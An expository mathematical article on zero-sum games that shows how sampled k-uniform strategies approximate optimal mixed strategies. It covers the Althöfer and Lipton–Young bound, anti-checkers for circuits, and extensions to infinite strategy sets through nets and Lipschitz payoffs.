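# Approximating mixed equilibria of zero-sum games with finitely many sampled strategies

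## Zero-sum games, mixed strategies and approximate equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Players often do best by randomising, because an opponent can exploit a predictable choice. When each player has finitely many options, linear programming finds the best probabilities. When the options form a continuum, such as positions on a line or divisions of troops among battlefields, the best strategy may spread its probability over infinitely many of them, but a mixture of finitely many can still come close to it.

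Player MIN picks x from a set X, and player MAX, without seeing that choice, picks y from a set Y. MIN then pays MAX the amount u(x,y). Each x and each y is called a pure strategy. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise. This loses no generality for bounded payoffs, since shifting and rescaling them leaves the best strategies unchanged.

Suppose MIN picks x and MAX picks y, both in [0,1], and the payoff is the distance u(x,y) = |x−y|, which MIN wants to minimise and MAX wants to maximise. If MAX settles on one number, MIN can match it and make the payoff 0. If MIN settles on x, MAX can choose the farther end of the interval and get at least 1/2, and exactly 1/2 when x = 1/2. So with pure strategies MAX can guarantee only 0, while MIN can guarantee a payoff of at most 1/2. Randomising closes this gap, because if MAX picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, the expected payoff is x/2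 + (1−x)/2 = 1/2 for every x.

MAX's coin toss is a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over pure strategies. Let u(p,q) be the expected payoff when MIN and MAX draw their choices independently from mixed strategies p and q. The value V is the expected payoff when both play optimally, and in the distance game V = 1/2. Parrilo, in *Polynomial games and sum of squares optimization*, solves a similar game with payoff (x−y)² on [−1,1]: MAX plays −1 and 1 with equal probability, MIN always plays 0, and the value is 1.

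MIN has other optimal strategies in the distance game besides the point 1/2. MIN's expected distance from y is largest when y is at one end of the interval. At y = 0 it equals the mean of MIN's distribution, and at y = 1 it equals one minus that mean. Every distribution with mean 1/2 is therefore optimal for MIN, including the uniform distribution over the whole interval, which uses infinitely many points even though one is enough.

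### When a value exists

Suppose MIN commits to a mixed strategy p and MAX knows it. MAX gains nothing by randomising in reply, because the payoff of a mixed reply is an average of the payoffs of pure replies and cannot exceed the largest of them. The worst payoff for MIN is therefore the maximum of u(p,y) over pure strategies y. The upper value of the game is the smallest such maximum that MIN can achieve by choosing p. The lower value is the largest payoff that MAX can guarantee by committing first to a mixed strategy. It never exceeds the upper value, and the game has a value when the two are equal.

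John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the max-min and min-max values over mixed strategies are equal whenever the strategy sets X and Y are finite. Finiteness matters because mixed strategies are then finite lists of probabilities. These lists form a closed and bounded set in a finite-dimensional space, and a continuous function on such a set always attains its maximum and minimum. Both players therefore have optimal strategies, and any pair of optimal strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by deviating alone.

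Conversely, if (p,q) is an equilibrium, then u(p,y) ≤ u(p,q) ≤ u(x,q) for all x and y. The first inequality implies that the upper value is at most u(p,q), and the second implies that the lower value is at least u(p,q), so both equal u(p,q). All equilibria of a zero-sum game therefore have the same payoff, which is not true of two-player games in general.

Irving Glicksberg extended the existence result to infinite strategy sets in 1952, assuming that the sets are compact and the payoff is continuous. A set of points in ordinary space is compact when it is closed and bounded. More generally, every sequence in a compact set has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set, and for any radius r > 0 there are finitely many points such that every strategy is within distance r of at least one of them. Stein (2007), in *Characterization and Computation of Equilibria in Infinite Games*, derives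 the theorem from the finite case with a proof that shows where each assumption is used.

A continuous payoff on compact strategy sets is uniformly continuous, so for any ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that moving a strategy by less than δ changes the payoff by less than ε, wherever the move starts and whatever the opponent plays. Because the strategy sets are compact, each contains a finite grid with every strategy less than δ from a grid point. The game restricted to the two grids is finite, so it has a mixed equilibrium. In the full game, a player who deviates to a strategy off the grid gains at most ε, because some grid point gives a payoff within ε of that strategy's. The sets of mixed strategies are also compact, so as ε shrinks to zero, some subsequence of these approximate equilibria converges. The expected payoffs converge too because the payoff is continuous, so the limit is an exact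 equilibrium.

If either assumption is dropped, the conclusion can fail. Stein's counterexamples have a single player, which is equivalent to a game where MIN's choice doesn't affect the payoff. Suppose MAX receives y for choosing any y below 1 and 0 for choosing y = 1. MAX can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so no strategy is optimal. The same happens with the continuous payoff y if the strategy set excludes 1. The failure is mild, since the value is still 1 and MAX can get within any ε > 0 of it.

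Suppose both players pick a number from [0,∞), and MAX wins if MAX's number is larger. Against any distribution MIN uses, MAX can pick a number large enough to win with probability arbitrarily close to 1, and MIN can do the same against MAX. The lower value is therefore 0 and the upper value is 1, so the game has no value. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) gives a smooth version of this game, so an unbounded strategy set can prevent a value from existing even when the payoff is smooth.

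A game can have a value even if its payoff is not continuous. Gover (2020), in *Duality Theorems and Vector Measures in Optimal Transportation Theory*, proved that a game on compact sets with a bounded measurable payoff has a value if the payoff is continuous in just one player's strategy. If it is continuous in neither player's strategy, the game may have no value.

### Exact equilibria with infinite support

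The support of a mixed strategy is the set of pure strategies it plays with positive probability or, for a continuous distribution, the smallest closed set with probability one. Glicksberg's theorem guarantees an equilibrium but does not bound the size of its support.

Optimal strategies can be complicated even when the payoff has a simple formula. In *A Rational Game on the Square*, Oliver Gross of the RAND Corporation gives a game whose payoff is a continuous ratio of two polynomials with rational coefficients, yet each player's only optimal strategy is the Cantor measure. A number drawn from this distribution has base-3 digits that are each 0 or 2, chosen by independent fair coin flips. These numbers make up the Cantor set, which is what remains of [0,1] after removing the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. The set is uncountable but has total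 length zero. The distribution gives every single point probability zero and has no density.

Stein gives a general recipe for games of this sort, following an earlier construction, and it shows how a payoff can force such a strategy on both players. Let c₁, c₂, c₃, … be the moments of the Cantor measure, so that c_k is the average of x^k under it, and set

u(x,y) = Σ 2^(−k) (x^k − c_k)(y^k − c_k), summing over k = 1, 2, 3, …

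These payoffs lie between −1 and 1. If MIN plays the Cantor measure, the first bracket in every term averages to zero, so the expected payoff is 0 whatever MAX does. The same holds with the roles exchanged, so it is an equilibrium for both players to play the Cantor measure, and the value of the game is 0.

Now let q be any optimal strategy of MAX, with moments q_k, and let f(x) be the expected payoff when MIN plays x against it:

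f(x) = Σ 2^(−k) (q_k − c_k)(x^k − c_k)

Since q guarantees MAX the value, f is never negative. But the average of f under the Cantor measure is 0, so f is zero on a set of full Cantor measure, and such a set is infinite. A power series that converges beyond [0,1] and has infinitely many zeros in [0,1] is zero everywhere, so every coefficient of f is zero and q_k = c_k for all k. The moments of a distribution on [0,1] determine it, so q is the Cantor measure. The same argument applies to MIN.

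The same proof works if the Cantor measure is replaced by any two distributions on [0,1] without finite support, one for each player, and it gives a continuous game with that pair as its only equilibrium. Glicksberg and Gross (1951), in *Continuous Games with Given Unique Solutions*, had already shown that any pair of distributions on the interval is the unique solution of some continuous game. Gross's example is more surprising in one respect, because its payoff is a ratio of polynomials with no obvious sign of the equilibrium, while Stein's payoff explicitly includes the moments of the target distribution. Parrilo cites another game by Glicksberg and Gross with a rational payoff whose value is transcendental, meaning that, like π, it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

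This behavior also occurs in natural games, such as Colonel Blotto games. Two commanders each divide one unit of force among n battlefields, the larger force wins each field, and the payoff is the number of fields won minus the number lost. *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (Gross and Wagner, 1950) studies the version in which force is infinitely divisible.

With equal armies and three or more battlefields of equal worth, no optimal strategy puts positive probability on any single allocation. Suppose one did. The opponent could copy that allocation, then move a small amount of force to the other fields from whichever field with any force is least likely to be tied. Ties on the other fields would become wins, ties on the weakened field would become losses, and if the amount were small enough, almost all other results would stay the same. The wins would outweigh the losses, so the opponent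 would gain, which is impossible against an optimal strategy. Every optimal strategy therefore has uncountable support.

This classical Blotto game has equilibria, but Glicksberg's theorem does not cover it because its payoff jumps when one force overtakes the other. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) studies a continuous variant in which the result on a field rises linearly from −1 to 1 as the difference in forces goes from −c to c. The theorem covers this variant for every c > 0, and the payoff approaches the classical one as c shrinks.

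There are also classes of games that always have an equilibrium with finite support. *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2018) studies one such class, in which the payoff is a finite sum of products of functions that each depend on one player's strategy. Outside such classes, a computer can generally only approximate an equilibrium, because it can store only finitely many numbers.

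### Approximate equilibria

A mixed strategy is ε-optimal if it guarantees its player a result at most ε worse than the value V. For a strategy p of MIN this means u(p,y) ≤ V + ε for every y, and for a strategy q of MAX it means u(x,q) ≥ V − ε for every x. It is enough to check pure replies, for the reason given above. An ε-approximate equilibrium is a pair of ε-optimal strategies, one for each player.

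In such a pair neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating. The proof takes two lines:

Let p and q be ε-optimal mixed strategies for MIN and MAX in a zero-sum game with value V, and let u(p, q) be MAX's expected payoff. MAX can get at most V + ε against p, and u(p, q) ≥ V − ε because q is ε-optimal, so MAX gains at most 2ε by deviating. Similarly, MIN loses at least V − ε against q, and u(p, q) ≤ V + ε because p is ε-optimal, so MIN also gains at most 2ε by deviating.

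The two possible gains add up to at most 2ε, since u(p,q) cancels out of their sum, leaving the maximum of u(p,y) minus the minimum of u(x,q).

Many authors define the approximation by the gain from deviating. In the survey *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017), for instance, a pair is an ε-Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε this way. The two conventions differ by at most a factor of two. An ε-approximate equilibrium in the sense used here is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. Conversely, both strategies in an ε-Nash equilibrium are 2ε-optimal. This holds for p because u(p,q) is at most V + ε, so MAX can get at most V + 2ε against p, and it holds for q by symmetry.

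The simplest candidates for approximation are k-uniform strategies. A k-uniform strategy picks uniformly from a list of k pure strategies, repeats allowed, so its support has at most k points and only the list has to be stored. In the distance game, let MIN pick uniformly from the list 0.3, 0.6, 0.9. The mean is 0.6, so MAX's best reply is y = 0, which gives an expected payoff of 0.6. MIN's strategy is therefore 0.1-optimal. Let MAX pick uniformly from the list 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, which means playing 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. MIN's best reply is x = 1, which gives an expected payoff of 0.4, so MAX's strategy is also 0.1-optimal. Against each other, the two strategies give an expected payoff of 0.48. MAX could raise it by 0.12 by switching to 0, and MIN could lower it by 0.08 by switching to 1. These two gains add up to 2ε = 0.2.

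Whether a strategy is ε-optimal for MIN depends on the value of the game and all of MAX's possible replies, but not on the strategy MAX actually uses. We can therefore approximate each player's optimal strategy separately and then combine the results. From here on, we approximate MIN's optimal strategy, so we only need to check that the approximating strategy p satisfies u(p,y) ≤ V + ε for each pure strategy y of MAX.

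For any ε > 0, every continuous game on compact sets has an approximate equilibrium in which both players use finitely many pure strategies. Adam and colleagues note this, and it already follows from the grids in Stein's proof. The size of those grids is a poor guide to how many strategies are needed. In the distance game, ten points suffice to put every number in [0,1] within 0.05 of one of them. If a strategy consisted of ten such numbers, and the payoff could change by as much as the largest change in any one of them, the same construction would take ten billion points. How many pure strategies does MIN need for a given ε, and does that number depend on the size of the strategy sets?

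## Sampling from an optimal strategy in a finite game

Suppose MAX has a finite number c of pure strategies. Then for every k greater than ln(c)/(2ε²), MIN has an ε-optimal k-uniform strategy. This bound does not depend on how many pure strategies MIN has. Althöfer (1994), in *On sparse approximations to randomized strategies and convex combinations*, and Lipton and Young (1994), in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved this result independently. Likewise, if MIN has r pure strategies, MAX has an ε-optimal k-uniform strategy for every k greater than ln(r)/(2ε²).

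### The proof

Let p be an optimal mixed strategy for MIN. Draw k pure strategies x₁, …, x_k independently from p, and let MIN pick uniformly from this list. A pure strategy that p plays often tends to appear several times, which is why k-uniform strategies allow repeats.

Now fix one pure strategy y of MAX. Against y, the list gives MIN an expected payment equal to the average

(u(x₁,y) + u(x₂,y) + … + u(x_k,y)) / k.

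The k terms are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, each with expectation u(p,y), which is at most V because p is optimal. By Hoeffding's inequality (1963), the chance that the average of k such numbers exceeds its expectation by ε or more is at most e^(−2kε²), whatever their distribution. So the chance that MIN's average loss from playing the list against y is V + ε or more is also at most e^(−2kε²). For ε = 0.1, this bound is about 0.37 at k = 50 and about 0.00005 at k = 500.

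This is not enough, because y was fixed before the draw. An ε-optimal strategy must meet its guarantee against every reply, including the one against which the sampled list does worst. The union bound covers all the replies at once, since the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The events need not be independent, which matters here because the same k draws determine the averages for all of MAX's strategies.

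We say that the list fails against y if MIN's loss there is V + ε or more. MAX has c pure strategies, so the chance that the list fails against at least one of them is at most c·e^(−2kε²). This bound is less than 1 exactly when k is greater than ln(c)/(2ε²). For any such k, some list of k pure strategies fails against none of them. With that list, MIN's loss is less than V + ε against every y, so the list is ε-optimal.

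If payoffs lie between some other minimum and maximum, the error becomes ε times the difference between them. For example, with payoffs from −50 to 50, ε = 0.1 means an error of 10.

The proof uses the optimality of p only to show that u(p,y) is at most V, and the rest works for any mixed strategy. For every mixed strategy p of MIN and every k greater than ln(2c)/(2ε²), applying Hoeffding's inequality in both directions gives a list of k strategies whose payoff differs from that of p by less than ε against each of MAX's strategies. The theorem about optimal strategies is a special case. The published review of *Computing sparse approximations deterministically* (1996) states Althöfer's result in the more general form.

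### How the number of strategies grows

Suppose ε = 0.1 and MAX has a million pure strategies. Then 2ε² = 0.02 and ln(c) is about 13.82, so 691 strategies are enough for MIN. At k = 691, the chance of failure against any one reply is just under one in a million, so the chances for all million replies add up to about 0.996. At k = 690, they add up to slightly more than 1, and the argument no longer works.

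With ε = 0.1, MIN needs 1,382 strategies if MAX has a million million pure strategies. Doubling the number of MAX's options adds about 35 strategies to MIN's list, and squaring it only doubles the list. Greater accuracy lengthens the list much more, because its length is proportional to 1/ε². Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the list a hundred times longer, or 69,078 strategies when MAX has a million pure strategies. In *Approximate Nash Equilibria via Sampling*, Babichenko and Peretz (2013) report that Althöfer also proved that the logarithm is necessary in general, which a later section discusses.

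The size of X does not appear in the formula because MIN's list only has to pass c tests, one for each of MAX's pure strategies, however many strategies the optimal mixture uses. If MIN has a trillion pure strategies and MAX has a thousand, MIN needs a list of 346 and MAX needs a list of 1,382, so the player with more strategies needs the shorter list. X can even be infinite, as long as MIN has an optimal strategy to draw from. If Y is infinite, however, ln(c) is infinite too, and the union bound gives nothing without a further idea, such as the nets in the next section.

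When c is small, MIN can do better than sampling. Kalyanaraman and Umans (2007), in *Algorithms for Playing Games with Limited Randomness*, show that if one player has c pure strategies, the other needs at most c for an exact equilibrium. These strategies generally have unequal probabilities, so the mixture is not k-uniform. At ε = 0.1, the sampling bound requires fewer than c strategies only when MAX has more than about 280 pure strategies.

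The proof needs only a positive chance of success, and k = 691 guarantees little more than that. If k is at least ln(c/δ)/(2ε²), the chance of failure is at most δ. For a million replies and ε = 0.1, 922 draws give a good list with probability at least 99%. So anyone who already has an optimal strategy can shorten it by drawing from it and checking the result. A later section covers how to find a good list without knowing the optimum.

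Short lists are useful for several reasons. Kalyanaraman and Umans point out that playing a mixture over m pure strategies takes at least log m random bits, so a player with few random bits cannot play a mixture with a large support. *Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games* (2024) adds that mixtures with many strategies are hard to interpret and carry out. In very large games, writing down an optimal strategy can take more space than any computer has.

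### What "small supports suffice" covers

The fact that small supports suffice in zero-sum games is folklore in game theory and computer science. Babichenko and Peretz call sampling from an equilibrium a well-known method and credit Althöfer with introducing it. In *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* (2004), Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues attribute the theorem to Althöfer, to Lipton and Young, and to Ilan Newman, who had used the same argument in 1991 to save random bits in communication.

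The same argument applies outside game theory, in Newman's setting. Two people hold n-bit inputs and want to compute some function of both while exchanging few bits. Their messages can depend on a shared random string, and for every pair of inputs the answer is wrong with probability at most 1/3. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) gives the proof that a short list of strings can replace the unlimited supply of random ones. For any one pair of inputs, at least 60% of t sampled strings give the right answer, except with a probability that falls exponentially in t. There are 2^(2n) pairs, so by the union bound some list of length proportional to n works for all of them. One person can then privately pick a random string from the list and send its position. For 1,000-bit inputs, the formula above gives a list of about 156,000 strings, so sending a position takes 18 bits.

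The folklore claim is correct for a fixed additive error and a bounded range of payoffs, but it does not extend to exactly optimal strategies. Suppose both players pick one of a million boxes, and MAX gets 1 for picking the same box as MIN and 0 otherwise. MIN's only optimal strategy is to pick each box with probability one in a million, since MAX would otherwise pick MIN's most likely box. So V is 0.000001, and an exactly optimal strategy for MIN needs all million boxes.

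For an additive error of 0.1, ten boxes are enough, far fewer than the theorem's bound of 691. If MIN picks each of the ten with probability 0.1, MAX wins with probability 0.1, which is less than V + 0.1. But MAX wins 100,000 times as often as under optimal play. To keep the loss at most 10% above V, MIN can't pick any box with probability above 0.0000011, so MIN needs at least 909,091 boxes.

When the value is close to the minimum payoff, a small relative error generally requires a long list. With payoffs between 0 and 1, algnotes' *Sparse strategies for zero-sum matrix games* shows that a list of length proportional to ln(c)/(Vε²) can bring MIN's loss within a factor 1 + ε of V. In the box game that formula gives more than a billion, which is no help with only a million boxes. A wide range of payoffs raises the bound for a similar reason. If payoffs can be as high as a million and MIN wants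 to be within 0.1 of the value, the ε in the theorem becomes one ten-millionth, and the bound for a million replies rises to about 690 trillion.

Exact equilibria often have large supports even in games without any special structure. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) cites a proof that in symmetric games with random payoffs, an equilibrium strategy uses about half of all the pure strategies on average. With a million strategies, that is about 500,000, while 691 sampled strategies are enough for an error of at most a tenth of the payoff range if the payoffs are bounded. The paper also notes that many methods for solving games assume that exact equilibria have small supports, and it finds that this held in tens of real-world games. The sampling theorem does not imply this empirical finding.

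The difference between additive and relative error also affects how hard a game is to solve. Fortnow and colleagues study succinct games, in which a small circuit computes any entry of a payoff table too large to write out. Finding the exact value of such a game can take exponential time, but an approximate value has a short certificate. If MIN has a list that keeps the average payoff at or below 0.53 whatever MAX does, and MAX has one that keeps it at or above 0.47 whatever MIN does, then V lies between the two numbers. They prove that approximating the value within a constant factor is strictly harder than approximating it within a constant additive error, unless the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes built on NP, collapses to its second level. Short lists are not enough for a relative approximation, which has to distinguish a value of 0 from a tiny positive one.

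### Choosing after MAX has moved

Lipton and Young also consider a version of the game in which MIN commits to a small set S of pure strategies, sees MAX's move and then plays the best member of S. The error in this version is relative. If the smallest payoff is 0, MAX has c pure strategies and k is at least the logarithm of c to base 1 + ε, then some set of k strategies keeps the payoff at or below (1 + ε)V whatever MAX plays. When c is a million, 145 strategies keep the payoff at most 10% above V, and 20 keep it at most 2V.

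Lipton and Young omit the proof, but it is short. Draw k strategies independently from MIN's optimal mixture and fix a reply y. Each draw has expected payoff at most V against y, and payoffs are never negative, so by Markov's inequality its payoff exceeds (1 + ε)V with probability less than 1/(1 + ε). All k draws therefore exceed (1 + ε)V with probability less than (1 + ε)^(−k), which is at most 1/c. By the union bound, the probability that this happens for any of the c replies is less than 1, so some set of k strategies contains, for every reply, a strategy with payoff at most (1 + ε)V.

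The bound does not include 1/ε² because MIN needs only one good member of the list, rather than a good average over it. In the box game, two boxes are enough to reduce MIN's loss to 0, since MAX's single pick cannot match both. This loss can be less than V because MIN sees MAX's move, which the original game does not allow.

Complexity theorists had used this kind of argument since 1978, when Leonard Adleman showed that a fixed list of random strings can replace fresh randomness in an algorithm. As *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) explains, the proof runs the algorithm on each n-bit input with n + 1 independent random strings. If each string works with probability at least 1/2, the probability that they all fail on a given input is at most 2^(−(n+1)). There are 2^n inputs, so with probability at least 1/2 the list contains at least one working string for each. The proof gives no efficient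 way to find such a list.

### Small randomised programs

Lipton and Young's main application is a game that Andrew Yao introduced in 1977. MIN picks a program, MAX picks an input, and the payoff to MAX is the program's running time on that input, or another measure of the resources it uses. A mixed strategy for MIN is a randomised algorithm, and a mixed strategy for MAX is a probability distribution over inputs. Since the game has a value, the expected payoff of the best randomised algorithm on its worst input equals the average payoff of the best ordinary program on the hardest distribution of inputs.

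Researchers had used this equality mostly to prove that randomised algorithms cannot be fast, by exhibiting a hard distribution of inputs. It was less useful in the other direction, because the randomised algorithm it guarantees may be a mixture of exponentially many programs, with a description too long to write down. With sampling, about 0.35n/ε² programs are enough for MIN to come within ε of the optimum, as a fraction of the payoff range, because there are 2^n inputs of n bits. For 1,000-bit inputs and ε = 0.1 that is 34,658 programs, while the number of possible inputs has 302 digits.

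The same theorem applied to MAX gives short lists of hard inputs. If programs have s-bit descriptions, there are at most 2^s of them, and there is a list of about 0.35s/ε² inputs on which every program's average cost is at least the value of the game minus ε. The length of this list depends on the size of the programs, not on the length of the inputs.

### Anti-checkers

A Boolean circuit is a fixed network of logic gates, and its size here is the length of its description in bits. Suppose that, for a given yes/no question about n-bit strings, every circuit of size s gives the wrong answer on at least one string. Different circuits might err on different strings, and there are 2^n strings in all. An anti-checker is a short list of strings such that every circuit of size s gives the wrong answer on a substantial fraction of the list.

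Lipton and Young prove that anti-checkers exist for every yes/no question that is hard enough. Let C be the size of the smallest circuit that answers the question correctly on all n-bit strings, for n above some fixed threshold. If s is at most Cε²/(3n), there is a list of s/ε² strings on which every circuit of size s errs at least 1/2 − ε of the time. With ε = 1/3, the list has 9s strings and every circuit of size s errs on at least one sixth of them, provided s is at most C/(27n). For example, if a question about 1,000-bit strings needs a circuit of at least 27 billion bits, there is a list of nine million strings on which every circuit of a million bits errs at least one sixth of the time.

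The proof uses the sampling theorem once for each player. MIN picks a circuit of size s, MAX picks an n-bit string, and MIN pays 1 if the circuit is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let the value be V = 1/2 − δ. Sampling MIN's optimal strategy gives slightly more than n·ln(2)/(2δ²) circuits such that, for every string, a majority of them are right. A circuit that takes their majority vote is therefore always right, and its size is roughly ns·ln(2)/(2δ²). This size cannot be smaller than C, which is at least 3ns/ε², so δ is at most about 0.34ε. The value of the game is therefore close to 1/2, and even the best mixture of small circuits is right on its worst string with probability only slightly above 1/2.

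Sampling MAX's optimal strategy then gives the list. There are at most 2^s circuits, so s·ln(2)/(2(ε − δ)²) sampled strings suffice to bring MAX within ε − δ of the game's value. Every circuit then errs on at least a 1/2 − ε fraction of them. Since δ is at most about 0.34ε, the list needs at most about 0.8s/ε² strings, which is within the claimed bound of s/ε².

Lipton and Young call it surprising that such lists exist, since getting a fraction of a fixed list right looks much easier than being right on all 2^n strings. The bound is also close to the best possible. A circuit of size proportional to ns can memorise the correct answers for the whole list, so no list of this length can be hard for circuits much larger than s. The result can also be used to prove that small circuits exist. Some circuit of size 27ns answers the question correctly on every string if, for every list of 9s strings,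 there is a circuit of size s that errs on less than a sixth of the list. A circuit that stores an anti-checker can also produce inputs that are hard for all somewhat smaller circuits by picking random entries from its list.

Lipton and Young also apply the theorem about choosing after MAX has moved to running time. They look for a small set of inputs such that every correct program of size s takes longer than time t on at least one of them. Such a set exists, with size proportional to s, if every correct program that runs in time proportional to nt has size much larger than ns. Instead of taking a majority vote, they run several programs side by side and stop when the first one finishes.

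Researchers have since adapted anti-checkers to other kinds of computation. *Quantum Meets the Minimum Circuit Size Problem* (2021) proves a version for quantum circuits. In *Solving One of Many Instances Is Almost as Hard as Solving One*, Chukhin, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) use the same steps for formulas, which are circuits that feed each gate's output into only one other gate. A formula's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates. They show that if a function of n bits requires formulas whose depth exceeds t by more than a constant times log n, then there is a set of inputs such that no formula of depth t is correct on two thirds or more of them.

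Chukhin and colleagues use von Neumann's theorem to get a distribution of inputs that is hard for all shallow formulas at once. To turn it into a finite set with no repeats, they remove the most probable inputs, which a formula could memorise, and include each remaining input independently with a probability proportional to its weight. Bernstein's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that takes the variance into account, bounds the probability that any given formula does well on the set, and a union bound over all formulas of depth t completes the proof.

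These proofs show that hard lists exist but give no efficient way to find them. *Localizability of the approximation method* (2022) notes that no known polynomial-time algorithm outputs the anti-checkers of a given function.

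## Infinite strategy sets: nets, Lipschitz payoffs and the union bound

Stein's grids show that finitely many pure strategies bring both players within any ε > 0 of the value of a continuous game on compact sets. In an older proof, Wald (1950, *Statistical Decision Functions*) cuts each strategy set into finitely many pieces, so small that moving within a piece changes the payoff by at most ε. He picks one strategy from each piece and gives it all the probability that a mixed strategy had spread over the piece. This changes the expected payoff by at most ε whatever the opponent does, so the finite game on the chosen strategies has a value within ε of the original game's value.

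Peng and Peng (2026), in *The Reverse Mathematics of Mixed Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, turn the grid argument into a search a computer could carry out. They round every payoff on a fine grid to a nearby fraction, then try mixtures with rational probabilities until they find one from which no player can gain ε/4 by deviating in the rounded game. If the grid is fine enough and the rounding close enough, no player can gain ε by deviating from that mixture in the original game.

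Exact equilibria are harder to compute. Peng and Peng prove that their existence is equivalent to weak König's lemma, which states that every infinite tree of binary strings has an infinite path. The equivalence holds over a weak base theory in which, roughly, only computable sets have to exist. Some infinite computable trees have no computable infinite path, so some computable games have no computable exact equilibrium. This happens even in zero-sum games on [0,1] whose payoff is an everywhere-convergent power series with rational coefficients.

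Finite mixtures also suffice for some payoffs with jumps. Mertens (1983), in *The Minmax Theorem for U.S.C.-L.S.C. Payoff Functions*, assumes compact strategy sets and allows each player's payoff to jump up, but never down, when that player's strategy reaches a limit point. He prefers finite mixtures partly because they always give a well-defined expected payoff, whereas with continuous mixtures and an irregular payoff, the result can depend on whose choice one averages over first.

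Like Stein's, these proofs give no useful count of the strategies that a player needs.

### Why the union bound fails

Sampling gives short lists of strategies in finite games, but the proof adds up the chance of failure over all of MAX's replies. With infinitely many replies, that sum is infinite for every k.

The sum in the union bound is often far too pessimistic. It counts the replies 0.5 and 0.500001 separately, although if the payoff is smooth, a list that does well against one must do almost equally well against the other. But finite lists do sometimes fail. Mertens reports an example by Harold Kuhn, given here with the players' roles exchanged. MIN picks a number x in [0,1], MAX picks a continuous function φ from [0,1] to [0,1] whose average is 1/2, and MIN pays φ(x). MIN can guarantee an expected payment of 1/2 by picking x uniformly, and MAX can guarantee it by picking the constant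 function 1/2, so V = 1/2.

If MIN uses any finite list of numbers, MAX can choose a function that equals 1 at every number on the list and drops steeply on either side, so that its average is still 1/2. The payoff is then 1, the maximum possible. So no finite mixture is ε-optimal for MIN for any ε below 1/2, even though the payoff is bounded and changes no faster than φ does. This happens because MAX has too many essentially different functions to choose from.

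### Nets, covering numbers and Lipschitz payoffs

A net of radius r in Y is a finite set of points such that every strategy in Y lies within distance r of one of them. The covering number N(r) is the smallest size of such a net, and it makes "too many" precise. Many authors call these sets epsilon-nets, but computational geometers also use that name for something else.

On the interval [0,1], the five points 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 form a net of radius 0.1. Four points are too few, since each covers a length of at most 0.2. In general, the smallest number of points in a net of radius r is N(r) = ⌈1/(2r)⌉. Under the maximum norm, the distance between two points in the cube [0,1]^d is their largest difference in any coordinate. Each point then covers a cube with sides of length 2r, and N(r) = ⌈1/(2r)⌉^d.

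A payoff u is L-Lipschitz in y if |u(x,y) − u(x,y′)| is at most L times the distance between y and y′, for every x, y and y′. Moving y by 0.01 changes the payoff by at most 0.01 when L = 1, but when L = 1,000, moving y by only 0.001 can change the payoff from 0 to 1.

The distance game |x−y| has Lipschitz constant L = 1. The payoff (x−y)² on [−1,1] ranges from 0 to 4, and dividing it by 4 also gives L = 1. In the continuous variant of Colonel Blotto that Adam and colleagues study, the result on a field rises with slope 1/c, so L grows without limit as c approaches 0 and the variant approaches the classical game.

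Kuhn's game has L = 1 if the distance between two functions is the largest difference between their values, but MAX's set has no finite net of radius below 1/2. Consider an infinite sequence of steep waves that switch between 0 and 1, each twice as fast as the one before. Any two of them differ by 1 at some point of the interval, so no function is within less than 1/2 of both. A net of radius below 1/2 would therefore need a separate function for each wave. The constant function 1/2 alone is a net of radius 1/2.

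### The net-and-sampling theorem

Let u be L-Lipschitz in y, and let r, ε₁ > 0. If k > ln N(r)/(2ε₁²), then MIN has a k-uniform strategy that guarantees a payoff of at most V + ε₁ + Lr against every y.

The proof applies the finite theorem to a net of N(r) points and uses the Lipschitz condition for all other points. As in the finite case, we sample from an optimal mixture p. The union bound has only N(r) terms, so for this k some list has an average payoff below V + ε₁ against every point of the net.

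Now let y be any strategy for MAX, and let y′ be a net point within distance r of y. Moving from y′ to y changes the payoff of each strategy on the list by at most Lr, so the average payoff also changes by at most Lr. The average payoff against y is therefore less than V + ε₁ + Lr, which proves the theorem.

The argument uses only one Lipschitz step, from y to y′ in the sampled average. Uniform convergence, a stronger property that statisticians often want, requires the sampled average to stay close to u(p,y) from above and below for every y. Proving it takes a second Lipschitz step, from y′ back to y in the payoff of p, which brings the total error to ε₁ + 2Lr. MIN doesn't need the second step because the optimal p already keeps the payoff at or below V for every y, and it doesn't matter how far below V the payoff u(p,y) lies. MIN would need both steps to imitate an arbitrary mixture p.

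MIN may have no optimal strategy to sample from, for instance if MIN chooses x > 0 and pays x. But for every η > 0, some mixed strategy guarantees V + η, and a sample from it gives V + η + ε₁ + Lr. We can remove the extra η because k is strictly greater than ln N(r)/(2ε₁²). The proof therefore still works with ε₁ − η in place of ε₁ for some small η, and the total is again V + ε₁ + Lr.

The set Y need not be closed, and the theorem uses only one radius r. For Kuhn's game with r = 1/2, we have N(r) = 1, and the theorem bounds the payoff by 1/2 + ε₁ + 1/2, which is no better than MIN's worst-case loss. No argument could guarantee a smaller loss in this game, because the worst case occurs.

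### Smoothness only in the opponent's variable

The proof never compares two strategies of MIN, so the payoff can depend on x in any way. Suppose MIN picks a number x in [0,1], and pays y if the hundredth binary digit of x is 1 and 1 − y if it is 0. The payoff rule switches about 2^100 times as x runs from 0 to 1, but for each fixed x the payoff has slope 1 or −1 in y, so the theorem gives the same k as for the distance game. In this example, MIN can play exactly optimally by mixing two numbers with different hundredth digits. MIN's strategy set doesn't need a notion of distance, and could consist of computer programs.

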